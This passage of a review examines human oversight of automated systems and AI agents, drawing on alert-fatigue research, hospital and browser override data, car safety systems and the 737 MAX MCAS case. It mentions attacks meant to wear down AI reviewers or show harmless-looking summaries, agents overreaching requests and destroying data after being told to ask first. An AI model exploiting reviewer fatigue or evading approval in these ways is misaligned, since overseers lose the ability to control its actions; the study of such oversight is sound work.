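Critics doubt that these results apply outside the laboratory. Most of the 18 experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested expert operators in a full-scale simulator and did not find the trade-off, as they report in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Wickens and colleagues accept that the degree of automation had no effect there but deny that the experiment was a proper test. In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning write that after twenty years of realistic simulator studies, models of this kind have been little use in predicting performance. However, Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, tested experts with three realistic levels of automation and confirmed some of the laboratory findings.

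The dispute matters more when a person has to take over a task than when they approve a single action. When an agent pauses for approval, the reviewer only has to judge one proposal. But when Claude Code hands control back after repeated denials, the user may have to understand an hour of work they did not follow. The handover comes when the task is already going badly, which is roughly the situation these experiments tested.

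### Complacency and automation bias

In a 2010 review of research on overtrust, Parasuraman and Manzey related two failures, complacency and automation bias, to how people allocate attention. Complacency means checking an automated process less often than it needs. Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice instead of looking at the evidence. It leads to errors of omission, when people don't act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice.

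Complacency appears mainly when people have other work to do. In the classic experiments, participants flew a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while software monitored the engine gauges. They missed more of the software's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied, but noticed most failures when monitoring the gauges was their only job. This may partly explain why Anthropic's testers, who had code to write, stopped far fewer wrong actions than Yan's participants, who only had to judge requests.

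Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices. Practice didn't eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. Reminding reviewers to read each request carefully, or giving the job to senior engineers, therefore probably won't help much.

An approval request can itself create automation bias, because a proposed action is advice. Attackers can also exploit the bias. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. Pilots supervising an autopilot do not normally face such attacks.

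Showing operators more of what the automation is doing has had mixed results as a remedy. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found that it helped when automation controlled single components of a system. The benefit did not reappear in the third experiment, where automation carried out whole procedures, which is much closer to what an AI agent does.

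### Alarms, silence and rare events

Joachim Meyer, who studies warnings, distinguished between complying with an alarm, which means responding when it sounds, and relying on it, which means taking its silence as a sign that all is well. False alarms should mainly reduce compliance, and misses should mainly reduce reliance.

In 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested how an aid's misses and false alarms affect the people using it. In their study, 32 students did a tracking task while an imperfect aid watched another system for faults. An aid that often missed faults seemed to reduce only reliance. An aid that gave many false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and hurt overall performance more. People who kept finding nothing wrong evidently lost confidence in the aid as a whole.

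A guard that requests approval only for risky actions works like such an alarm. When an action runs without a request, the user is trusting the guard to have caught any risk. If every action needs manual approval, the user can't take the absence of a request as a sign of safety. Each request shows only that the agent is trying to act, so a request for a dangerous action looks as routine as the rest.

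Even an accurate alarm is usually wrong if the danger is rare. Suppose that a fraction $\pi$ of an agent's actions are harmful, and that the guard flags a fraction $h$ of those and a fraction $f$ of the harmless ones. The chance that a flagged action is harmful is

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{h\pi}{h\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a guard catches 95% of harmful actions and flags 2% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 actions, it flags an average of 9.5 of the 10 harmful ones and about 200 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only 4.5% of its alarms, or one in 22, are correct, but only about one in 20,000 of the actions it doesn't flag is harmful.

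For half its alarms to be correct, the guard would have to flag fewer than about one harmless action in 1,000. Anthropic's classifier flagged four in 1,000 in the company's March tests and missed 17% of harmful actions. At the same rate of one harmful action in 1,000, about one in six of its flags would be correct.

If the guard in the first example pauses on every flag, the user answers 21 harmless requests for every harmful one, and learns from each harmless one that requests don't matter. The user doesn't learn this from false alarms if the guard instead blocks the actions and tells the agent why.

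### Why attention to requests declines

"Alert fatigue" covers at least three processes, and they call for different remedies.

Habituation means that people respond less to a stimulus as it repeats, whatever the stimulus means. They would habituate to approval requests even if every request concerned a real danger. Changing how requests look can restore some attention for a while, and showing fewer of them helps for longer. Most of the field evidence comes from warnings in hospitals and web browsers.

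People also learn from false alarms what to expect. In experiments that Bliss, Gilson and Deaton reported in 1995, most participants responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. This is a reasonable adjustment to an unreliable signal, so the remedy is a guard that raises fewer false alarms, and neither a rest nor a new design will reverse it. A reviewer who refused 4.5% of the example guard's requests without reading them would stop 4.5% of the harmful actions. That is below the 5.1% at which asking stopped being worthwhile at any level of risk in the earlier branch example.

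People with a high workload can miss even a new, trustworthy alarm because their attention is already taken. Griffiths and colleagues asked their students every three minutes how hard they were working and how tired they felt. Students resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when their workload was above their own average, or when they were more tired than usual. When workload is the problem, it would help to hold a request until the user finishes a piece of work, or to have someone else review it.

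In practice, the effects of repetition, false alarms and heavy workload are hard to separate. Before a fatal train collision in Washington in 2009, dispatchers were receiving about 8,000 track-circuit alerts a week, or one every 76 seconds. The alerts were frequent enough to cause habituation, enough of them were false for dispatchers to learn to ignore them, and they also created a heavy workload.

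The decline among Anthropic's testers over a session is also consistent with all three explanations. An experiment could distinguish them. If habituation is the cause, changing how the request looks after the fortieth prompt should help. If the testers are tired, a half-hour break should help. If neither works, the testers have probably learned that requests are harmless, and including dangerous commands more often should make them read the requests again.

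Participants in Yan's screening group saw only ten requests, most of them for overreaching actions, and still approved nearly half of those actions. Alert fatigue from repetition, false alarms and workload explains very little of this, so rarer and more accurate requests would not have fixed the problem.

### What carries over to AI agents

Pilots train for years, learn their aircraft's modes and watch one aircraft at a time, whereas many users of agents have no training in supervision and may run several agents at once on instructions in ordinary language. An agent has no fixed modes to learn, and can respond to the same request differently on different days. If trained pilots struggled to predict a flight computer, users will probably find it harder to predict an agent, so they seem at least as likely as pilots to approve an action that goes further than they intended.

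Other differences make the user's job easier than the pilot's. A paused agent can wait until tomorrow, whereas an aircraft keeps descending while the pilot thinks. This removes much of the time pressure that hurt pilots' performance in Olson and Sarter's study. The user can also ask the agent to explain in plain words what a command does, though the answer may be wrong or misleading.

The mechanisms in these experiments apply to AI agents better than the numbers do. In Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, the software failed one time in five, by not acting. An agent's dangerous errors are often actions, and in ordinary work they are presumably much rarer than that. Rarer errors should make complacency worse, but these experiments can't show by how much.

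Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the most pessimistic case in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer." They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" (1983), which is that the more a system does, the less its operator practices the skills needed to step in. They add that an agent's user has to pursue a goal while checking a large, fast stream of the agent's work, and that extended use erodes the judgment this checking requires.

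The first half of this argument is well supported, because studies of complacency show that attention falls within a single session. The claim that people lose skills over months of supervising agents has weaker support. Mitchell and colleagues cite self-reports from developers, research on other kinds of automation, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is a different activity from reviewing an agent's commands. Their conclusion is plausible, but testing it would require a study that assesses the same reviewers before and after months of the work.

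Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, though they don't measure it in a deployed product. Developers may train agents on signals such as user approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make the next approval even less careful. The older experiments could not have captured this danger, because an ordinary autopilot doesn't change in response to what its pilot lets through.

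They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, but reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorize. They partly accept another objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but argue that no interface can fix exhaustion from long sessions. Hossain and colleagues' results fit this view, since their best screen prevented many unsafe approvals but far from all.

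The research on alarms seems to favor fewer requests, to protect the reviewer's attention, but the research on recovery suggests that a user who decides less will also understand less when the agent needs help. One way to reconcile these findings is to ask fewer questions and make each one require a real choice. "Delete these 14 branches?" is easy to approve by reflex. "Only the copies on your machine, or the ones on the server too?" has no default answer, so it keeps the user involved in choosing the action, the stage at which the meta-analysis found the steepest loss. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this moves the decision from level 5 down to level 3. It works only if the agent or guard can tell what the user has not yet decided, and the guards in the authorization tests often had no way of knowing.

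Mitchell and colleagues list several remedies, including planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. This would measure a reviewer's reliability directly, but testing one person would take a long time. If a reviewer catches 14% of errors, a company would need about 46 planted ones to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points. The planted errors could be divided among a team, but the team's average wouldn't show which reviewers read the output. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the scores to judge performance.

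## Field studies of warnings and overrides in hospitals, browsers and cars

Doctors, web users and drivers have had automatic warnings for decades, so researchers can measure what people do when their own patients, accounts and cars are at stake. Override rates from hospitals and browsers are evidence of how people react to a block, a question or a correction in real work, but they can't predict how often people will approve an agent's mistakes. This is because the software in these settings usually checks an action that the person chose. A doctor who overrides a drug warning has already decided on the drug, while a user who approves an agent's command may never have thought about that command.

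### A block that changed prescribing and delayed treatment

Hospital doctors order drugs through software that checks each order for known dangers. Doctors can override many of its warnings, called soft stops, but they can't override a hard stop. In a randomized trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a "nearly hard stop", which falls between the two, for prescriptions of the blood thinner warfarin together with the common antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both drugs are much more likely to have bleeding complications.

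According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the researchers randomly divided 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals into two groups. In one group, a window blocked the order when a clinician ordered both drugs for a patient. The clinician could override the block by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, or by phoning the pharmacist. In the other group, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber with a warning, which was the hospital's usual safeguard.

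With the near-hard stop, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes for 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the other group. That short window may exaggerate the difference, because it would miss a doctor who changed the order after a later phone call.

The hospital's ethics board ended the trial after about six months because four patients in the near-hard-stop group had to wait for a drug they needed. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days, although according to Penn Medicine none of the four came to harm. The board had originally objected to the trial because it thought the stop would so obviously help that withholding it from half the clinicians would be unethical.

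For every 100 alerts, the stop led clinicians to abandon about 44 more orders and delayed treatment for about two patients. If clinicians were right to abandon all those orders, the stop would do more harm than good only if a delay were more than about 21 times as harmful as a completed order. That is possible, because a completed order only raises the risk of bleeding, while a patient who goes three days without a blood thinner may develop a clot. Some of the abandoned orders were presumably also justified. Penn Medicine notes that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. The study's main result measured what clinicians ordered, so it can't show which harm was greater. The hospitals went back to phone calls from pharmacists.

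Doctors could override the stop quickly only for the one exception its designers had foreseen. A doctor with any other good reason had to make a phone call, which Penn Medicine describes as deliberately inconvenient. The stop took up a few minutes of a doctor's time at most, but it could leave a patient without treatment for days.

### Other hard stops, and ways around them

A 2018 review by Powers and colleagues at Yale covered 32 articles on hard stops in medical software. According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, 11 of the 15 studies that measured care delivery found an improvement. Three of the four studies that compared hard stops directly with soft ones favored hard stops. None of those four compared rates of patient harm, so the evidence for hard stops is mainly about what clinicians did.

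Three of the ten studies that reported on users' experience found that clinicians disliked the stops and that some worked around them. Doctors at one hospital avoided a note template that required them to record the purpose of chemotherapy. In another study, users seemed to enter false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the stop. A false entry is worse than an override, because the next doctor may rely on it. A blocked user of an AI agent could similarly give the guard a false reason for an action, and both the guard and the agent would then rely on it.

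Hospitals also use a mild form of correction. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, an interview study of administrators and prescribers, describes order forms that come pre-filled with three, five or seven days of opioids. The doctor sees the pre-filled amount before signing the order. A guard could similarly fill in a cheaper option for an agent's purchase and leave the user to confirm it.

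### What an override means

Doctors override 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, according to an often-cited range repeated in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at one Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts in 2020.

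The doctors' most common reason for overriding (33%) was that they would monitor the patient as the alert recommended. Another 27% said they would adjust the dose as recommended. These doctors continued with the order but claimed to be following the advice, so their overrides may not reflect alert fatigue. Some may have picked a convenient reason to close the window. Still, *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* is right to warn against equating overrides with inattention or unsafe care.

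Override rates can also be much lower. In a sample of 46,212 medication alerts described in *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, doctors overrode 22 to 29%, depending on the type of visit.

What doctors know about a patient can greatly affect whether they override a warning. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 37% of the warnings overall, but 60% when the patient had a record of taking such a painkiller before and only about 4% otherwise. They were evidently not dismissing every warning by reflex. A patient's past use gave them some reason to think the drug was safe, though it doesn't prove that they were right.

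Users of AI agents may also approve requests because of something they know, which is another reason not to take a high approval rate as a sign of inattention.

### Fewer and better alerts

If doctors ignore alerts because most are irrelevant, removing the irrelevant ones should help. Nine Dutch intensive care units tested this by switching, in random order, to software that warned only about drug combinations with a high risk for their patients. Among 9,887 patients, there were 35.6 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations before the switch and 26.2 after it. After adjustment for differences between patients and units, the reduction was 12% (95% confidence interval 5 to 18%). Healthcare in Europe's *Reducing high-risk drug combinations in the ICU* reports that patients also had shorter stays and better monitoring when doctors couldn't avoid a risky combination.

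This is good evidence for well-chosen alerts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer alerts, because four of the nine units had not used such alerts before and went from none to a few.

Sheba Medical Center in Israel replaced fixed rules with machine learning. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that the new system produced almost 100 times fewer alerts, which were five times as relevant and led to more than eight times as many changes in prescriptions. If the last figure describes changes per alert, as it presumably does, the new system prompted only about a twelfth as many changes in total. That would still be an improvement if the lost changes were trivial, which a hospital would have to check. A guard that sends fewer of an AI agent's actions for approval needs the same check, because a high rejection rate per request doesn't show which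 actions no longer trigger a request.

*Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for a US health agency, found moderately strong evidence that drug alerts in general reduce medication errors and weaker evidence that they prevent injuries. The net benefit was hard to estimate because most studies measured either the benefits or the harms, not both.

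### Certificate warnings in two browsers

Browsers warn users about malware and phishing sites by checking a list with very few false alarms. Certificate warnings are less reliable. They appear when a website can't prove its identity, which may mean an attacker is impersonating it but often means its owner set it up badly.

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded 25.4 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox users could override. The table shows how often users clicked through to the site.

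| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

More than nine in ten Firefox users who saw a malware or phishing warning stayed away from the site, which challenges the idea that everyone ignores warnings. People ignored certificate warnings, which had the most false alarms, far more often. The data came from people who had agreed to share it, and the Firefox certificate figure came from users of a pre-release version.

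The difference between the two browsers' click-through rates for certificate warnings is harder to interpret because Firefox remembered a user's exception by default, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one suspicious site but visits another nine times. Firefox would show two warnings and record a click-through rate of 50%, while Chrome would show ten and record 90%, even though the person made the same choices. Repeated requests can inflate approval rates for AI agents' actions in the same way.

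Chrome also did not let users override warnings on certain sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter. Such warnings made up 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings, compared with 1% of Firefox's. Akhawe and Felt excluded them from the click-through rates, so Chrome's figures leave out the sites where users would probably have been most cautious. They estimate that this could account for up to 15 percentage points of the 37-point difference between the browsers.

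Extra clicks probably explain little of the gap. Firefox required three clicks to get past a certificate warning and Chrome only one, but 85% of Firefox users who reached the last step went ahead. For malware warnings, Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one, yet Chrome users clicked through more often. People seem to decide once and then click as many times as required, so adding an "Are you sure?" to an agent's approval request would probably achieve little. Strom's phone call did deter people, perhaps because it took effort and involved someone who could argue back.

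The wording of the first screen mattered more. Chrome's first screen explained what was wrong with the certificate, and its click-through rate ranged from 57.4% for expired certificates to 81.8% for those from an untrusted issuer. Firefox gave the details in its last dialog, where the click-through rate varied little by type of error. Chrome users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of certificate warnings, and nobody in the Firefox sample opened "Technical Details". A fact that should affect the user's decision has to be in the request itself, as it was on Hossain and colleagues' best approval screen.

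People may ignore warnings more often in experiments than in real use. In earlier laboratory studies, 55 to 80% of participants clicked through a very similar Firefox certificate warning, compared with 33% in real use. In one of those studies, 46% of participants said they clicked because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. Anthropic's testers may have had the same motives, so developers working on their own projects might stop more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. The size of the difference between the laboratory and real use is uncertain because the browser warning's wording had also changed.

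### Warnings over several weeks

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed people for longer than most laboratory studies do. They measured brain activity and eye movements over five days and found that people habituated to a repeated warning. In a separate three-week experiment, participants downloaded Android apps and decided whether to accept the permissions each one requested. They heeded the warnings much less by the end.

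Changing how the warnings looked slowed this decline. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), a summary from the BYU Marriott School of Business at the researchers' university, reports that people paid attention to the varied warnings and heeded them 20% more of the time. Varying the appearance of approval requests is an easy improvement, although it does not reduce false alarms.

### A browser that corrects the address

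Websites can use HTTPS, which encrypts the connection, or the older HTTP, which lets an attacker read or alter the page. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025) announced in *HTTPS by default* that Chrome 154, scheduled for October 2026, would ask users for permission before their first visit to any public site without HTTPS.

Chrome first tries to correct the risk by attempting every connection over HTTPS, and it asks the user before continuing only if the site doesn't support it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chrome to Make HTTPS Mandatory by Default in 2026*. Chrome shows this warning only for sites the user is visiting for the first time or rarely visits, according to Android Authority's *Say goodbye to unsafe websites as Chrome makes key decision* (2025). Users can turn the setting off, according to a guide from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome.

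In 2013, Firefox made a different silent correction. If a page loaded one item, such as an advertisement, from a site on the malware list, Firefox dropped the item and showed the rest, while Chrome replaced the whole page with a warning. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people may not have believed such a warning about a website they trusted. Firefox's approach spared the user a decision, but if the list was wrong, the user would have had little chance of noticing what was missing.

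### Cars that brake and steer

Automatic emergency braking corrects the driver when there is no time to ask. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025) reports on a research partnership that matched equipment data for 98 million vehicles with 21.2 million crashes. Vehicles with the system had 49% fewer crashes into the back of another vehicle. This reduction rose from 46% for 2015–2017 models to 52% for 2021–2023 models. For crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside a vehicle, the reduction was only 9%.

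Warnings alone achieved much less than warnings combined with automatic braking. In the partnership's 2022 study, reported by Autoblog (2022), vehicles that warned the driver but didn't brake had 16% fewer crashes. Crashes with injuries fell by 19% with a warning alone and by 53% with braking as well. Cars with only a warning may differ from the others in age, price and drivers, but the gap is large.

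This doesn't mean guards should generally correct actions instead of asking. A driver about to hit the car in front may have only a second to react, while a paused agent can wait for hours. The car can also intervene without any information about what the driver wants, because almost nobody wants to crash.

Lane-keeping systems steer a drifting car back into its lane, but they cannot reliably distinguish drifting from a deliberate lane change when the driver doesn't signal. ITS International quotes a researcher at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, who warned that drivers may reject a "turn-signal nanny". Signaling supplies the missing information, much as a sentence stating the limits of a request did for the guards that Yang and colleagues tested.

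*Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) reports that IIHS checked 983 cars brought in for service and found the lane system turned on in only 51%. Drivers were more likely to leave a system on if it steered than if it only warned them, so the correction seems to have annoyed them less than the alerts did.

IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reports that by 2024 the share with the system turned on had risen to 87% of nearly 2,400 cars. The steering function was on in 76%, and another 11% had only the warning on, even though nearly all the cars could steer as well. About a quarter of the cars were therefore being driven without automatic steering, and almost half of those still had the warning on.

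The rise doesn't show that drivers had come to like the corrections, because carmakers had also replaced many beeps with vibrations and moved many off switches from a button to a menu. The study's lead author described the new designs as "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying". Someone who leaves a setting on may approve of it or may never have found the menu. Similarly, a high share of users in an agent's default mode doesn't show that they prefer it.

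The same study shows a tension between making a warning tolerable and making it noticeable. Drivers left visual speeding alerts on in 71% of cars but audible ones in only 14%. IIHS points out that visual alerts are easy to miss.

IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey of 1,260 owners of cars with partial automation. Some of these systems stay on when the driver adjusts the steering, while others switch off. Owners whose systems stay on were 40 to 48% less likely to say they would drive hands-free where most people would feel uneasy. This may be because drivers dislike having to reactivate the system, although the survey recorded only what people said they would do. Similarly, if rejecting one action ends an AI agent's whole run, users may approve a doubtful action to avoid starting again.

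### When people accept blocks and corrections

The three settings differ in who pays for a false alarm, largely because people have different options afterwards.

| Response | What the person can do next | Who pays for a false alarm | Does the person learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-hard stop on a prescription | enter one accepted reason, or phone a pharmacist | mainly the patient | yes |
| Soft stop on a prescription | override it | the doctor, in time | yes |
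| Browser warning with an override | leave or click through | the user, and the site if the user leaves | yes |
| Browser warning without an override | leave | the user and the site | yes |
| Firefox dropping part of a page | keep reading | the user and whoever supplied the item | no |
| Chrome switching to HTTPS | keep browsing | almost nobody | not through a warning |
| Emergency braking | drive on | the driver, and perhaps the car behind | yes, by feel |
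| Lane-keeping | steer against it, or turn it off | the driver | yes, by feel |

Hard stops plausibly work when exceptions are rare or the person has a quick way past them. Powers and colleagues' review offers some support, since one of its studies attributed clinicians' acceptance of a hard stop to how rarely it appeared. Chrome doesn't allow overrides on sites such as PayPal, which also fits because users rarely have a good reason to log in to a bank or payment site whose identity the browser can't verify. However, Akhawe and Felt didn't measure how many of those blocks were false alarms.

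Strom's trial fits the rule less well. Only about 2% of its alerts led to a known delay, and there was a quick exit for one common exception, but the board ended it anyway. Rarity isn't enough if a single exception can be serious, and the exit has to work for reasons the designers didn't foresee. Claude Code's hard denies have such an exit when the user is present, because the user can run the command themselves. If the agent is working overnight, nobody can do that until morning.

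A hard stop may also be unnecessary if the warning is accurate. More than 90% of users heeded Firefox's malware warning, although they were free to continue. Before replacing a pause with a block, a developer could test whether users still approve dangerous actions when nearly every request for approval is justified. Results from Yan's screening group suggest that many would, at least when the overreach does no obvious damage.

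People tolerate corrections if they are brief, obvious and seldom wrong. Emergency braking seems to fit this rule. IIHS found front crash prevention turned on in 96% of cars, although drivers can't disable it in many models. Lane-keeping is just as brief and obvious, but more drivers turn it off, probably because it more often corrects moves they intended.

Chrome's switch to HTTPS departs from the rule in the other direction. It lasts for the whole visit and most users presumably never notice it, but it is easy to accept because the user normally gets the same page from the same site. A guard could make this kind of correction to an agent's web requests without troubling anyone. Removing a recipient from an email is different because it changes who gets the message.

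## Case reports: systems that changed an instruction, and agents nobody stopped in time

A driver can feel emergency braking and can usually judge afterwards whether the car was right to brake, but other software has changed people's instructions in ways that were much harder to notice. Case reports can trace a failure step by step, including what the software did, who knew about it and what its makers changed afterwards. Two cases from 2026 also show how agents came to destroy data after their users had told them to ask first.

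### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and placed them differently, which made the aircraft less stable in certain conditions. To compensate, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, part of the tail, without any command from the pilots.

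The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS acted on the reading of only one. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, recounts that a Boeing employee asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Boeing kept the design, and in March 2016 it gave MCAS more authority to move the stabilizer at low speeds. A few hours later, Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

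The Boeing pilot who made the request described MCAS as "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning the crew wouldn't notice it. The FAA officials who agreed to the request didn't know about the redesign. Boeing had described MCAS to Southwest Airlines in a 2014 presentation, but the information didn't reach the airline's pilots.

In October 2018 a newly installed sensor gave false readings on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognized the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer. They landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention the switches.

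The next day another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 a false sensor reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed, killing 157 people.

MCAS was designed to repeat its commands. A pilot could counter it with an electric switch, but releasing the switch reset the system, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again if the angle-of-attack reading was still high (FAA, 2020). Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, whatever its current position, whereas a minimum-change filter would have calculated the smallest adjustment needed. The movements added up until the crew could no longer hold the nose up.

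The pilots also lacked an alert that Boeing had intended every 737 MAX to show when its two sensors disagreed. The alert didn't work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing knew this by August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020 and didn't tell its customers until after the first crash.

Unions at American Airlines and Southwest say their members learned of MCAS only after the Lion Air crash. Nine days after that crash, the FAA ordered crews to use a revised emergency procedure. It grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash. By the time the FAA approved a return to service in November 2020, Boeing had changed the software to compare both sensors, act only once per event and stop before the pilots lost control of the aircraft's pitch. Boeing had also made the disagreement alert standard and proposed new training.

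### Collision avoidance on the F-16

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from the pilot more completely than MCAS did, and pilots have largely welcomed it. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain map. When the predicted path touches the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up hard, then returns control to the pilot.

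Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student pilot who lost consciousness in a tight turn and was less than four seconds from hitting the ground when the system pulled the aircraft up. He could not have responded to an approval request. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, none of the F-16's six earlier warning systems had changed the accident rate. Incapacitated pilots couldn't respond to the warnings, and other pilots ignored them or switched them off because they came too early.

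The designers therefore had to find out how late the system could act. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how test pilots flew toward the ground, pulled up when they reached their own comfort limit and rated their anxiety. The tests showed when an automatic recovery would stop being a nuisance. The system has to act between that moment and the last moment when the aircraft can still clear the ground, a period called the "nuisance budget".

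The designers also ranked their aims: first do no harm, then avoid impeding the pilot, and only then prevent a collision. A guard for AI agents with the same ranking would let some harmful actions through to avoid interfering with legitimate ones. That ranking makes sense for a fighter pilot who flies close to the ground on purpose, but it would be a poor rule for an agent that can wait for an answer.

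Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because of its record of avoiding false alarms. The pilots also liked that its maneuver matched their training and that two arrows on their display move toward each other as a recovery approaches. The researchers worried that pilots might use the arrows to fly more riskily. The evidence comes only from test pilots, and two of the researchers worked for organizations that helped develop the system.

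Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the collision-avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The counts probably date from different times. Both organizations developed the system, but even a single save is unusually convincing evidence, because an unconscious pilot diving toward the ground would almost certainly have died without it.

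### Which differences mattered

| | MCAS as first delivered | F-16 collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | a high reading from one sensor | a predicted path that meets the terrain |
| Timing | whenever the reading was too high, with repeats | the last moment at which recovery is possible |
| End of the correction | could start again five seconds after the pilot countered it | control returns once the danger has passed |
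| Training | none on MCAS for most pilots | briefings on what the system does |
| Notice at the time | no display showing that MCAS was acting | arrows that converge before it acts |
| Way to stop it | switches that cut power to the stabilizer | the pilot can turn it off |

These are different aircraft with different crews, so the comparison can't isolate one cause. The crash records are more helpful, and they most strongly support the single sensor as a cause, because a false reading set off MCAS in both crashes and on the flight the day before the first. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* also points to the single sensor and the lack of any safeguard if it failed. Comparing two sensors can't show which one is right, but a disagreement is reason enough for the software to leave the controls alone.

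Good evidence also suggests that MCAS's repeated activations mattered. Investigators testing the system in a simulator found that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations without a response from the pilot. After a single limited correction, the crew could still have flown the aircraft.

The evidence on training and disclosure is more mixed. The third pilot on the earlier Lion Air flight found the right switches even though Boeing had told very few pilots about MCAS. The Ethiopian crash happened four months after the FAA's emergency order, when pilots had begun to learn about the system. When Boeing simulated a false activation in 2012, one of its test pilots, who presumably knew about MCAS, took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds.

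So knowing about MCAS was neither necessary for a recovery nor enough to guarantee one, but it would probably have helped. A captain who understood what had happened would have had more reason to record the switches in the log, and the next crew could have started with a diagnosis. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that pilots would have benefited from a display showing each time MCAS engaged.

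Timing explains the crashes least well, because MCAS was responding to a false reading and its correction would have been wrong at any moment. Late timing helps explain why F-16 pilots tolerate their system. As with emergency braking, a correction in the last second before impact hardly ever overrides a deliberate choice. A guard can do the same by letting an agent draft an email freely and intervening only when the agent tries to send it, although it may still interfere with content the user wants.

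The FAA required that safe flight after a foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. A similar rule for agents would let a guard edit an action only if a wrong edit would do no serious harm when the user fails to notice it. Telling the user about an edit would still be useful, but the user's safety wouldn't depend on it.

### Spreadsheets that changed gene names

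Excel converts text that looks like a date into a date. This is convenient for most people, but it also changes gene names such as MARCH1 to 1 March. The date is visible in the cell, but nobody is likely to notice one altered cell in a list of thousands, so this is a silent correction by the definition used here.

In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (2016), Ziemann and colleagues searched the spreadsheets that accompanied papers in 18 journals from 2005 to 2015. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists in Excel files, 704 (19.6%) contained gene names that Excel had changed. Authors, reviewers and editors had presumably missed the errors, which were more common in prestigious journals, perhaps because those papers came with larger datasets.

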